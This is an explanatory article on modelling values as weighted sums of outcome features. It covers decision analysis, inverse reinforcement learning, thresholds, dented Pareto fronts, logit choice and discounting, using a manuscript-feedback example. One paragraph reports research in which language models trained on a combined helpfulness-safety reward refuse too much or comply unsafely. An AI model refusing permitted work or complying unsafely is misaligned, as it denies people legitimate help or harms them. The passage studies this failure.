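# Weighted sums of outcome features as a model of value differences

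## Values as a weighted sum of outcome features

A weighted sum of outcome features is a simple mathematical model of what an agent values, where the agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program. Each option has a list of scores for how its outcome does on features such as honesty or comfort, and the agent has a list of weights for how much each feature matters to it. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the matching weight. In the model, the agent chooses the option with the highest total.

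Decision analysts use the model to compare options that are better in one way and worse in another. It is also common in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The model also offers a simple explanation for moral disagreement. Two people can agree on every fact about a situation, reason without error, and still act differently because they give the outcome features different weights.

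### The parts of the model

A *state* is the situation in which an agent has to choose. An *action* is something the agent can do there, and an *outcome* is what comes of it. A *feature* is a measurable respect in which outcomes differ, such as honesty, comfort or harm avoided. An option's scores on all the features make up its *feature vector*, written φ (the Greek letter phi); a vector here is just a list of numbers in a fixed order. The agent has a *weight vector*, written w, with one number for each feature. The *weighted sum* for an option with k features is

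w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

and the agent picks the option for which this sum is highest.

A *reward function* gives each state or outcome a number for the agent to maximise, and a weighted sum of features is one such function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote the reward of a state s as R(s) = w·φ(s) and illustrated it with driving. The features φ include whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights w determine how the driver trades these off. A feature the driver wants to avoid, such as a collision, can take a negative weight. Alternatively, one can score the opposite feature, "collision avoided", and keep all the weights positive.

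To choose the features, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from the aims people name first and ask why each one matters. For example, people want a route without traffic or construction because both slow the trip, so the underlying aim is to save time, and the measurable feature is the trip's duration in seconds. A passenger's discomfort has no such natural unit, so Shi and Knox use a satisfaction rating as a proxy.

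The model is linear in the chosen features, not in the raw attributes of an outcome, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out. This makes it more flexible than the word "sum" suggests. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, gives an example in which one plan will certainly kill half the fish in a stream and another has an equal chance of killing all of them or none. Both plans lose half the fish on average, but Keeney thought most people would prefer the sure loss. A weight on the raw number of fish cannot produce that preference, but a weight on a feature that scores 10 if all the fish survive, 7 if half do and 0 if none do can, because the sure loss then scores 7 and the gamble averages 5. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call the assumption of a linear reward "not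 restrictive" because a feature may be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. This is mathematically correct, but in practice the model is only useful if the features are few and people can understand them, and it gives no weight to a consideration that nobody has listed as a feature.

### A manuscript on the day before submission

Suppose a friend has to submit a manuscript tomorrow and asks what you think of it. The draft has serious faults. You could give frank criticism, warm praise, or tactful criticism that mentions the main faults gently. On a scale from 0 to 10 for (honesty, comfort), frank criticism scores (10, 0), warm praise (0, 10) and tactful criticism (6, 6).

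Three people face this choice. Ana puts a weight of 0.7 on honesty and 0.3 on comfort. Ben's weights are the other way round, and Cleo weighs the two equally.

| Option (honesty, comfort) | Ana (0.7, 0.3) | Ben (0.3, 0.7) | Cleo (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism (10, 0) | 7 + 0 = 7 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Warm praise (0, 10) | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Tactful criticism (6, 6) | 4.2 + 1.8 = 6 | 1.8 + 4.2 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
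| Choice | Frank criticism | Warm praise | Tactful criticism |

Ana is frank, Ben praises and Cleo is tactful. All three work from the same six scores, so their choices differ without anyone misjudging the friend or the draft. Tactful criticism totals 6 for everyone, because its two scores are equal and each person's weights add up to 1. Ana chooses frankness because it totals 7 for her, and Ben chooses praise for the same reason. For Cleo, frankness and praise each total only 5, so she chooses tact, although it is best on neither feature. Between Cleo's weight on honesty and Ana's there is a threshold at which a person would be indifferent between tact and frankness.

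The sums also rank the options below the winner, which can show a compromise that first choices alone would not. Ana and Ben have opposite first choices, but tact is second for both. It scores 6 for each of them, against 7 for their first choice, so neither would lose much by settling for it.

### Shared features and personal weights

The model represents everything that is true of the options in φ and everything specific to the agent in w. Keeney made much the same distinction in environmental planning between an impact model, which predicts how each alternative will affect health, wildlife or the economy, and a preference model, which ranks those consequences. He complained that formal analysis usually stopped at the impact model and left decision makers to rank the consequences in their heads.

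Suppose Ben learns that his friend is thick-skinned and likes to hear the worst, so that frank criticism actually scores (10, 7). His sum for it rises from 3 to 3 + 4.9 = 7.9, which beats the 7 for praise, so Ben becomes frank even though his weights haven't changed. He might also have given the same answer if he had come to care more about honesty, which would be a change in his weights. Someone who hears only the answer can't tell which change happened, but they are different changes in the model, and evidence about the friend bears only on the change in scores.

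All this assumes that people share the features, so that they mean roughly the same thing by "honesty". In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that a society shares the meaning of each value, while each agent gives it a different importance. They acknowledge that people may not share a meaning, since some understand fairness as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of work. In the manuscript case, if Ben thinks that praising the good chapters and keeping quiet about the rest is fairly honest, he and Ana disagree about a score as well as a weight. In a companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption for fields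 such as medicine, where there is near-consensus on what the values mean. They cite the World Values Survey, in which people from different countries hold diverging opinions, as evidence that the importance of values varies.

Where the assumption holds, the model needs very little information about each agent. With two features and weights that add up to 1, a single number describes Ana's values completely. A list of her preferences between every pair of twenty possible answers to the friend would need 190 entries.

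The same number also applies to cases Ana has never met. Suppose the friend next asks about a conference talk, and the only possible replies are a blunt correction at (8, 2) and vague encouragement at (3, 9). Ana's sums are 6.2 and 4.8, so she corrects. Ben's are 3.8 and 7.2, so he encourages. Cleo's are 5 and 6, so she also encourages, which would have been hard to guess from her tactful answer about the manuscript. Abbeel and Ng relied on this kind of transfer when they argued against teaching a car to drive by copying an expert's path. The traffic is different every time, so the path is no use, but the expert's trade-offs still apply. They write that reinforcement learning is founded on the presupposition that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

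Researchers can also keep the features fixed and change the weights to see what a different agent would do. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) does this with a model that assigns a value to each movement open to a player. With weights of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 on three features, the best movement in one situation is backward and to the right. When the researchers raise the weight on the third feature, possession in the attacking third of the pitch, from 0.2 to 1.0 without retraining the model, the best movement becomes forward and to the right. They present this as a check on how sensitive the valuations are to tactical preferences.

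Weights can also show how two people differ when both would describe their priorities in the same words. The first of the two papers by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The scores are negative because they represent time and fuel used. A driver who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability, with weights (2, 1), gets −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. She takes the motorway, although efficiency matters more to her, because the fuel saved makes up for the lost time. A driver with weights (3, 1) would get −7.4 and −7.5 and go through the city. Both drivers could truthfully say that they care more about efficiency than about sustainability. The ratios 2 and 3 show how much more, provided that both drivers measure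 time and fuel in the same units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note for their own example.

Some differences in weights don't change what people do. Someone with weights (0.8, 0.2) cares more about honesty than Ana does but gives the friend the same frank answer. Brown and colleagues define a robot as sharing a human's values if its policy, the rule that determines what it does in every state, is one of the best possible policies under the human's reward function, even if the robot's weights differ from the human's.

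### Where the model comes from

Philosophers were adding up goods long before the notation w·φ existed. In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed 1780, published 1789), Jeremy Bentham told legislators how to assess an act. For each person affected, the legislator sums the values of the pleasures the act brings and subtracts the sum of the pains, then adds up the results for everyone. The value of a pleasure depends on such things as its intensity, duration and certainty. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this calculation before every moral judgment, only to keep it in mind. *Bentham on Mensuration (2013)* argues that he regarded a refusal to calculate as a refusal to be rational, even though he knew that pleasure is subjective and that a legislator can assess it only indirectly.

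Bentham's sum has no personal weights. Honesty can enter it only through the pleasures and pains that honesty causes, so two people who agreed on all the facts would have to reach the same balance. Ana and Ben could not both have done the calculation correctly. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports one part of Bentham's procedure, adding across people. If a society's preferences satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem gives no reason to think that honesty and comfort add up within one person's values.

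The personal weights came with multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In its additive form, each attribute of an outcome has its own utility, scaled from 0 to 1, and a scaling constant that serves as its weight. Applications soon compared different parties over the same attributes. Keeney describes a study of nuclear power plants on the New England coast that gave separate utility functions to environmentalists, utility companies, regulators and local groups. All four functions covered the cost, the number of people living within fifteen miles, the temperature of the released water and the capacity of the site. He argued that such comparisons show where the parties agree and disagree, and sometimes suggest an option they all like.

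Keeney and Raiffa called their approach prescriptive. They offered it to people who wanted help with a hard decision, and did not claim that people already think that way or that adding is always right. Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010), in *Decision making under certainty and with multiple objectives*, call the additive function the "simplest and most important" of its kind, but say that it applies only under certain conditions. Philosophers dispute whether moral considerations meet those conditions.

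Decision analysts ask people about their trade-offs and use the answers to recommend a choice. Computer scientists then reversed this process with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from people's choices and infers the reward function that would explain them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms of this kind that later work builds on, including one for linear rewards. According to Shi and Knox, Ng and Russell favoured linear rewards because these keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, with any curvature built into the features. Ng and Russell also found a problem that persists in the field, which is that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

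Abbeel and Ng adopted the linear form four years later for a practical reason. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights for driving well. Their algorithm therefore looks for a way of driving that scores about as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown weights, and it can succeed without finding those weights. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum, the resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest difference in any state. Shi and Knox now combine the two traditions. They follow the advice in Keeney's later work to decide what one values before looking at the options, and they fit the weights by showing a person invented pairs of outcomes and asking which outcome in each pair she prefers.

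## How a change of weights reverses a choice

An agent comparing two options, a and b, prefers a when w·φ(a) is greater than w·φ(b). Subtracting the second sum from the first gives

w·φ(a) − w·φ(b) = w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) = w·Δφ

where Δφ is the *feature difference*, a's feature vector minus b's. The agent therefore prefers a exactly when w·Δφ is positive. It prefers b when w·Δφ is negative and is indifferent when it is zero. The value of w·Δφ is a's lead over b.

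In the manuscript example, the feature difference between frank and tactful criticism is (10, 0) − (6, 6) = (4, −6). Frank criticism scores four points higher on honesty and six points lower on comfort. With Ana's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted difference is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, so she prefers frankness. Cleo weighs the two features equally, which makes the difference 2 − 3 = −1, so she prefers tact.

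Features on which two options score the same do not affect the choice between them. If all three replies take ten minutes to give, their difference on time is zero, so Ana makes the same choice whether she values her time highly or not at all.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the choice either, because it multiplies every lead by that number without changing its sign. With weights of 7 and 3, Ana's totals would be 70 for frankness, 60 for tact and 30 for praise, in the same order as before. We can therefore require the weights to add up to 1, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) does. Someone who comes to care twice as much about everything will also keep making the same choices, because a choice reverses only if the weights change relative to one another.

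### Threshold weights

If h is the weight on honesty, the weight on comfort is 1 − h. The score for frank criticism minus the score for tact is then 4h − 6(1 − h) = 10h − 6, which is positive when h is above 0.6. The score for tact minus the score for praise is 6h − 4(1 − h) = 10h − 4, which is positive when h is above 0.4. Frank criticism therefore scores highest when h is above 0.6, praise when h is below 0.4, and tact in between. The values 0.6 and 0.4 are *threshold weights*, at which a person is indifferent between two options.

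The same calculation works for any trade-off between two features. If one option is better by g points on the first feature and worse by l points on the second, it scores higher when the first feature's weight is above l/(g + l). For frankness against tact, the threshold is 6/(4 + 6) = 0.6.

Frankness and praise also have equal totals at a weight of 0.5 on honesty, but nobody's choice changes there because tact has a higher total than both. If tact were unavailable, the choice would change at 0.5. A threshold therefore depends on the options available as well as on the agent. For example, someone with a weight of 0.55 on honesty chooses tact when all three replies are possible (tact totals 6, frankness 5.5 and praise 4.5) and frankness when only frankness and praise are.

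Roijers and colleagues plot each option's total as a line against the weight. In the manuscript case, the line for frankness rises from 0 to 10 as h goes from 0 to 1, the line for praise falls from 10 to 0, and the line for tact stays at 6. The agent chooses the option whose line is highest, and the thresholds are the values of h at which a different line becomes the highest.

Such a graph is useful to a planner who doesn't yet know the weights. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that aims to reduce both travel times and pollution. Economists can put a price on lost time, but the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes constantly. Working out a new plan every day may take too much computation, so the operator can instead calculate in advance which plan is best at each price. When the price crosses a threshold, the operator switches plans,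 although each plan would still produce the same delays and pollution as before.

### Regions of weight space

Suppose the three people also care about usefulness, meaning how much the reply helps the friend improve the draft overnight. Frank criticism scores 2, because a discouraged friend with a long list of faults will fix few of them by morning. Tactful criticism scores 6 and praise scores 0. The feature vectors (honesty, comfort, usefulness) are now (10, 0, 2) for frank criticism, (6, 6, 6) for tactful criticism and (0, 10, 0) for praise.

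Three weights h, c and u that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for a person who cares about one feature only, and the original example, in which usefulness had no weight, lies along the edge between honesty and comfort. A person is indifferent between frankness and tact when

4h − 6c − 4u = 0

In the three-dimensional space of all possible weights, this equation describes a plane at right angles to the feature difference (4, −6, −4). The plane cuts the triangle along a straight line. Frankness scores higher than tact on one side of the line and lower on the other. The line starts at the old threshold, h = 0.6, on the edge between honesty and comfort, and ends at the middle of the edge between honesty and usefulness. A second line, whose equation simplifies to c = 0.6, separates tact from praise, so praise wins whenever comfort has more than 60% of the total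 weight, however the person divides the rest. The line between frankness and praise lies entirely in the area where tact beats both, so it doesn't affect anyone's choice.

Each option therefore wins in one region of the triangle. Each region is in one piece, because if two people both choose frankness, a person whose weights are halfway between theirs will choose it too. Frankness's lead over any other option under the halfway weights is the average of its leads under the other two people's weights, so it is also positive. As someone's weights move in a straight line from Ana's to Ben's, an option that stops winning can't win again later. The same is true with more than three features.

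A third feature can also reverse a choice without changing the balance between the first two. Suppose Ana starts to give usefulness a weight of u but keeps honesty and comfort in the ratio of 7 to 3. Her total for frankness becomes 7(1 − u) + 2u, or 7 − 5u, while tact still totals 6, so she chooses tact once u is above 0.2. It would be wrong to explain her new answer by saying that she had become kinder, because she still cares more than twice as much about honesty as about comfort.

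### Large changes without effect and small changes that reverse a choice

When the weights change, one option's lead over another changes by the sum of each weight's change times the options' difference on that feature. The choice reverses only if this more than cancels the existing lead. In the two-feature example, Ana's lead for frankness over tact is 1. Moving 0.1 of weight from honesty to comfort reduces the lead by 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 1 and leaves her indifferent. Moving 0.3 the other way, so that she cares only about honesty, raises the lead to 4 and does not change her choice. The choice reverses at an honesty weight of 0.6, so people with weights of 0.61 and 1 both choose frankness, while someone with a weight of 0.59 chooses tact.

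By her own weights, the person at 0.59 scores tact at 6 and frankness at 5.9, so she would lose only 0.1 by giving the answer that the person at 0.61 gives. For the friend, however, the two replies still differ by six points of comfort and four of honesty. Near a threshold, a small disagreement about values can therefore make a large difference to what happens to other people.

Some changes of weight do not affect a particular comparison. With the three features above, tact leads praise by six points on both honesty and usefulness, so moving any amount of weight from honesty to usefulness leaves tact's overall lead unchanged. Two people with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) have very different values, but for both of them tact leads by 3.

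A choice also reverses more easily when the chosen option has a smaller region of weights. With two features, frankness and praise are each chosen at 40% of the possible honesty weights, and tact at only 20%. Someone who chooses tact is therefore never more than 0.1 from a threshold, while someone at either extreme is 0.4 from one. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) describes a similar unevenness in design problems, where a formula for combining criteria may reach many different designs but select only a few of them at most of its settings.

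### Options that no positive weights can select

Suppose you could also give the friend a version of the tactful criticism that leaves out one of the main faults and is no gentler, scored (5, 6). The full version scores higher by (1, 0), so its weighted sum is higher by the weight on honesty, which is positive for all three people. The partial version is a *dominated option*, meaning that another option scores at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. When all weights are positive, a dominated option never has the highest weighted sum, because the better option has no lower score to offset its advantage. Someone with zero weight on honesty would be indifferent between the two versions, and someone with a negative weight would prefer the partial one.

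If a person chooses the weaker version, something other than her weights must explain it. She may have made a mistake, scored the replies differently, or cared about something missing from the list, such as keeping the conversation short. Changing the formula won't help much, because, as Roijers and colleagues point out, a dominated option loses under any scoring rule where improving one feature without worsening the others raises the total. They call this requirement "quite a minimal constraint".

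An option can also fail to win under any weights even though no other option dominates it. It is then called an *unsupported option*. Suppose a clumsy hedge, scored (4, 4), replaces tactful criticism. It is too vague to inform the friend and too awkward to comfort him. The hedge is kinder than frank criticism and more honest than praise, so neither dominates it. But it totals 4 for everyone whose weights add up to 1, and the better of the other two always totals at least 5. The hedge beats frankness only if the honesty weight is below 0.4 and beats praise only if that weight is above 0.6, so it can't beat both at once. A slightly better compromise, scored (5.1, 5.1), would win for anyone with an honesty weight between 0.49 and 0.51.

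The hedge fails because a coin toss between frankness and praise gives (5, 5) on average, which beats the hedge's (4, 4) on both features. The coin toss's weighted sum is the average of the weighted sums for frankness and praise, so if it is higher than the hedge's, at least one of theirs must be higher too. In general, an option never comes first under positive weights if some lottery over the other options dominates it. Conversely, if the list of options is finite, an option that no lottery dominates comes first, or ties for first, under some set of positive weights.

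Roijers and colleagues use an example with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None of the three dominates another, but choosing each of the first two half the time averages (1.5, 1.5), which beats the third. They add that such a lottery is sometimes unacceptable in practice, for example when deciding how to treat a patient. The friend with the manuscript might also object, because he will hear either the harshest criticism or false praise. The average of (5, 5) describes only what would happen over many such friends. The hedge loses under the weighted sum because of this lottery, even though a sensible adviser might refuse to use it.

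### Dents in the trade-off curve

The general result concerns the shape of the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which is the set of options that no other option dominates. On a graph of honesty against comfort, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The best option is the last one the line touches as it moves outward, towards higher scores. Changing the weights tilts the line, so it can touch a different option last.

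If the trade-off curve bulges outward everywhere, some slope will pick out each point on it. If part of the curve is dented inward, no slope will pick out the points in the dent, because the line always leaves them before it leaves the points on either side. Engineers commonly varied the weights to map out the whole curve. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why this method reaches all parts of the curve only when it is convex, meaning free of such dents. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) makes the same point using contour lines, which are straight for a weighted sum and so cannot touch the dented parts.

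*SURF* (2026) tests weighted sums on a quarter-circle of outcomes, where lower scores are better on both objectives. One end of the curve scores (1, 0), the other scores (0, 1), and the midpoint scores about (0.71, 0.71). With equal weights, the weighted sum is 0.5 at each end and 0.71 at the midpoint, so it favors the ends over the compromise. Evenly spaced weights produced only the two ends of this curve and of a second curve with a similar shape, while a non-linear rule produced 16 different points on each.

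The available options also affect how behaviour changes. With tact on the list, a person whose weights slowly shift from Ana's to Ben's goes from frankness to tact and then to praise. With only the hedge between the extremes, she is frank until her honesty weight falls to 0.5 and then switches directly to praise. An observer might conclude that her values changed suddenly, when they changed gradually and the list had no good compromise between frankness and praise.

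The dent matters only when the features conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) makes this point about harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act as an agent. In one of its searches for better harnesses, the early rounds left two harnesses, neither of which dominated the other, but by the last round a single harness was the best on both objectives. Then every set of positive weights selects the same option, so the shape of the curve makes no difference.

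Artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether the limitation is serious. Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agreed that objectives can be combined this way, but replied that no linear weighting will favour a solution in a dented part of the curve. An agent with a summed reward may therefore be unable to do what its users would like best.

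Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, apply the same argument to language models. They describe a cybersecurity expert who asks a model for code to analyse a vulnerability. A single reward that combines helpfulness and safety often leads the model to refuse too much or comply unsafely, when the expert needed a reply in between. The geometry explains this failure only if the intermediate reply lies in a dent. If that reply does well enough on both features, as tact does in the manuscript case, some set of weights will select it, and the fault may lie in the weights or the training.

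### Scoring rules that recover unsupported options

Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who can send equipment to a place with one mineral, a place with another, or a place with smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the third place because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though no prices for the two minerals would make it the most valuable. The owner's preference therefore does not follow a weighted sum of the two amounts.

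One alternative is the Tchebycheff rule, which compares each option with an ideal point and judges it by its largest weighted shortfall. If the ideal reply to the friend scores (10, 10), the hedge falls short by 6 on both features, frankness by 10 on comfort, and praise by 10 on honesty. With Cleo's equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for the hedge and 5 for each of the others, so Cleo chooses the hedge. Ana still chooses frankness, with a largest weighted shortfall of 3 against 4.2 for the hedge, and Ben still chooses praise. Anyone with an honesty weight between 0.375 and 0.625 chooses the hedge.

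Every option that is not dominated ranks first under the Tchebycheff rule for some set of weights, a result that Roijers and colleagues credit to Perny and Weng. They add a very small penalty for the sum of the shortfalls so that a dominated option never ties with a better one.

The rule needs an ideal point, but an agent that learns by trial and error usually doesn't know in advance how well it could do. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports experiments with such agents in which a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule was the most reliable of the alternatives tried on heavily dented curves, but the agents had to keep updating an estimate of the ideal point as they learned. Another drawback is that the score of a total reward isn't the sum of the scores of its parts. With an ideal of (3, 3) and equal weights, Roijers and colleagues calculate a score of −1.515 for a reward of (0, 3) and the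 same for (3, 0). These scores sum to −3.03, but the two rewards together reach the ideal, which scores 0. Standard methods for planning a series of decisions add up the scores of the separate steps, so they don't work with this rule.

Another way to make the hedge win is to keep the weighted sum but rescale the features, as Keeney did with the number of surviving fish. Suppose the first few points of honesty or comfort matter more than the last few, so that a raw score x should count as √(10x). The ends of the scale stay at 0 and 10, but a raw 4 now counts as about 6.3. The hedge becomes (6.3, 6.3) and wins for anyone with an honesty weight between about 0.37 and 0.63. Whether an option is unsupported therefore depends partly on how the features are scaled. Rescaling can't change whether an option is dominated if it keeps the scores in the same order, because it then can't turn a loss on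 a feature into a gain.

### The logit choice rule

So far, an option that is ahead by any amount wins every time. Real choices are less regular, and many models replace the sharp threshold with the *logit choice rule*, on which the better option is chosen more often, the larger its lead. For two options, the probability of choosing a over b is

P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·Δφ))

where e is about 2.718. A lead of zero gives a probability of 50%. Ana's lead of 1 for frankness over tact gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, if those are the only two replies she considers. The other 27% may represent slips, changes of mood, or considerations that the features leave out.

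| Weight on honesty | Lead of frankness over tact | Chance of frankness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.59 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.61 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 88% |
| 1.00 | 4 | 98% |

The reversal at 0.6 is now a gradual shift from mostly tactful to mostly frank. People at 0.59 and 0.61 behave almost identically, although they would choose differently under the sharp rule. People at 0.61 and 1 would make the same choice under that rule, but their probabilities of choosing frankness now differ by 46 percentage points. A single choice is also much weaker evidence of a person's weights. If Ana and Cleo each choose once between frankness and tact, they will make the same choice about 39% of the time.

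Under this rule, the overall size of the weights affects how consistently Ana chooses the option she prefers, but not which option that is. Doubling both of her weights doubles her lead to 2 and raises her chance of being frank from 73% to 88%. Halving them lowers that chance to 62%. Anyone who infers weights from choices has to distinguish their overall size from the ratio between them, which determines the preferred option.

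With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to e raised to the power of its total. If Ana considers all three original replies, she is frank 72% of the time, tactful 27% and full of praise 1%. Dominated and unsupported options also have some probability of being chosen. Cleo, choosing between frankness, praise and the clumsy hedge, would pick the hedge about 16% of the time, but no change in her weights could make it her most likely choice.

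The logit rule can also describe a population in which different members do different things. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model many copies of an AI agent that must either complete a task or observe a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that took it reproduce. If all the copies follow the higher weighted score, they all act alike, and they die out the first time the environment rewards the other action. Under a logit rule with fixed weights, some copies take each action, so the population survives.

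Fixed weights have a weakness in the same model. As long as the task has a positive weight, raising the value of completing it increases its lead without limit, and the probability of choosing it approaches 100%. Brennan and colleagues note that this happens even when people never reward the agent for completing the task. Choosing by probability makes the switch between the two actions gradual, but a large enough difference on one feature still outweighs a fixed difference on the other.

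## Choices whose consequences unfold over time

So far we have scored only your reply about the friend's manuscript, but that reply also affects what happens later. Suppose that after frank criticism the friend postpones the submission and rewrites the draft, so that next month you can praise it honestly, which scores (10, 10). After tactful criticism he fixes some of the faults, and next month you criticize the draft tactfully again, which scores (6, 6) again. After false praise he submits the draft, the journal rejects it, and he finds out that you had noticed the faults, which scores (0, −10). To compare the three replies, we need a way to add up scores from different times.

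### Policies, discounting and feature expectations

A *policy* π is the agent's rule for what to do in every state, and it may involve chance, such as a coin toss between two actions. An agent following a policy passes through a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each with its own feature vector. Most models of this kind give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, a point of comfort next month counts as 0.9 of a point now, and a point a year away counts as about 0.28.

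The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it produces on average. When the reward is a weighted sum, Abbeel and Ng show that the weights can come outside the total:

value of π = E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …]

= w·E[φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …]

= w·μ(π)

Here E means the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. The vector μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy, and Abbeel and Ng call these totals the policy's *feature expectations*. A policy's value is therefore the weighted sum of its feature expectations, just as a single option's value is the weighted sum of its scores.

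The second line follows from the first only because the same weights apply at every step. If Ana expected to care less about honesty next year, we could not factor a single w out of the sum. Each month's scores must also count in full, regardless of what happened in the other months. If a second harsh review hurts more because it is the second, the state has to record the first so that the comfort score can reflect it.

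With two features, a policy's feature expectations are just two numbers, however long the future is. Anyone who values outcomes by a weighted sum of those features can judge the policy from these numbers alone. Abbeel and Ng's program can therefore learn to drive well without finding out the expert's weights. If its policy's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, the policy's value is within ε of the expert's under any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

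### The manuscript with a second month

With a discount factor of 0.9, the total for frankness is (10, 0) + 0.9 × (10, 10) = (19, 9). The table gives the totals for all three replies and their value to Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose honesty weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Reply | This month | Next month | Discounted total | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | (10, 0) | (10, 10) | (19, 9) | 16 | 12 | 14 |
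| Tactful criticism | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (11.4, 11.4) | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| False praise | (0, 10) | (0, −10) | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

All three people now choose frankness. Frankness scores 7.6 higher than tact on honesty and 2.4 lower on comfort, so people prefer it when their weight on honesty is above 2.4/(7.6 + 2.4) = 0.24, down from 0.6 when only this month counted. False praise is now dominated, so no one with positive weights would choose it.

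Ben has switched from praise to frankness, though his weights are the same as before. He hasn't become more principled, since 6.3 of the 12 points that frankness is worth to him come from comfort next month.

The result depends on how much the future counts. For a discount factor γ, the threshold between frankness and tact is 0.6 − 0.4γ. Ben is frank if γ is above 0.75, tactful if it is between about 0.08 and 0.75, and full of praise if it is lower. He could give any of the three replies with the same w, so an observer can mistake patience for a concern with honesty.

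The choice also depends on what the agent expects to happen. Suppose frank criticism leads to a successful rewrite with probability p, and otherwise to another round of frank criticism next month, scored (10, 0). The expected total for frankness is then (19, 9p). Ana prefers frankness to tact for any p, Ben only if p is above about 0.90, and Cleo only if p is above about 0.42.

### The best achievable value

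For any weights, the best an agent can do is the highest value that any policy achieves:

V*(w) = the maximum of w·μ(π) over all policies π

In the two-month example, frankness is worth 9 + 10h to a person whose honesty weight is h, tact is worth 11.4 and praise is worth 1 − h. The best achievable value, V*, is therefore 11.4 until h reaches 0.24 and 9 + 10h after that. Because V* is the maximum of several straight lines, it consists of straight pieces and its slope never decreases as h grows, so it is convex. Roijers and colleagues describe this upper surface for policies in general. If there are finitely many states and actions, V* has finitely many pieces, because an agent with a weighted sum never needs a policy that involves chance or changes over time.

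The same policy is best throughout a piece, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change within it. This is how a large but finite penalty can have the same effect as a ban. At the edge of a piece, two policies are worth the same, so the value doesn't jump, but the agent switches from one policy to the other. As h passes 0.24, the best total changes from (11.4, 11.4) to (19, 9) in one step.

Kusari and How (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*. They wanted self-driving cars to adapt to a user's preferences immediately, without new training for each set of weights. They claimed to prove that the best achievable value changes smoothly with the weights, and that the policy therefore does too. But their proof only limits how fast the value can change. In the manuscript example, the value stays within a limit of that kind, never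 rising by more than 10 per unit of h, yet it has a kink at h = 0.24, where the policy switches abruptly.

In a small grid world, Kusari and How calculated the optimal values for six settings of the penalty for each move and fitted a curve to predict the values at other settings. The mean squared error was below 0.001 at four settings within the fitted range and 0.05 at one outside it. These results are consistent with kinks and don't show that behaviour changes gradually, because a curve can predict a continuous function well even if the function has kinks.

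### Convex coverage sets

A planner who doesn't know the weights yet, or who serves people with different weights, needs to have several policies ready. Roijers and colleagues define a *convex coverage set* as a set of policies that includes, for every possible weight vector, at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. In the one-month version of the example, the set has three policies, one for each reply. In the two-month version, frankness and tact are enough, even though people's weights may vary just as much.

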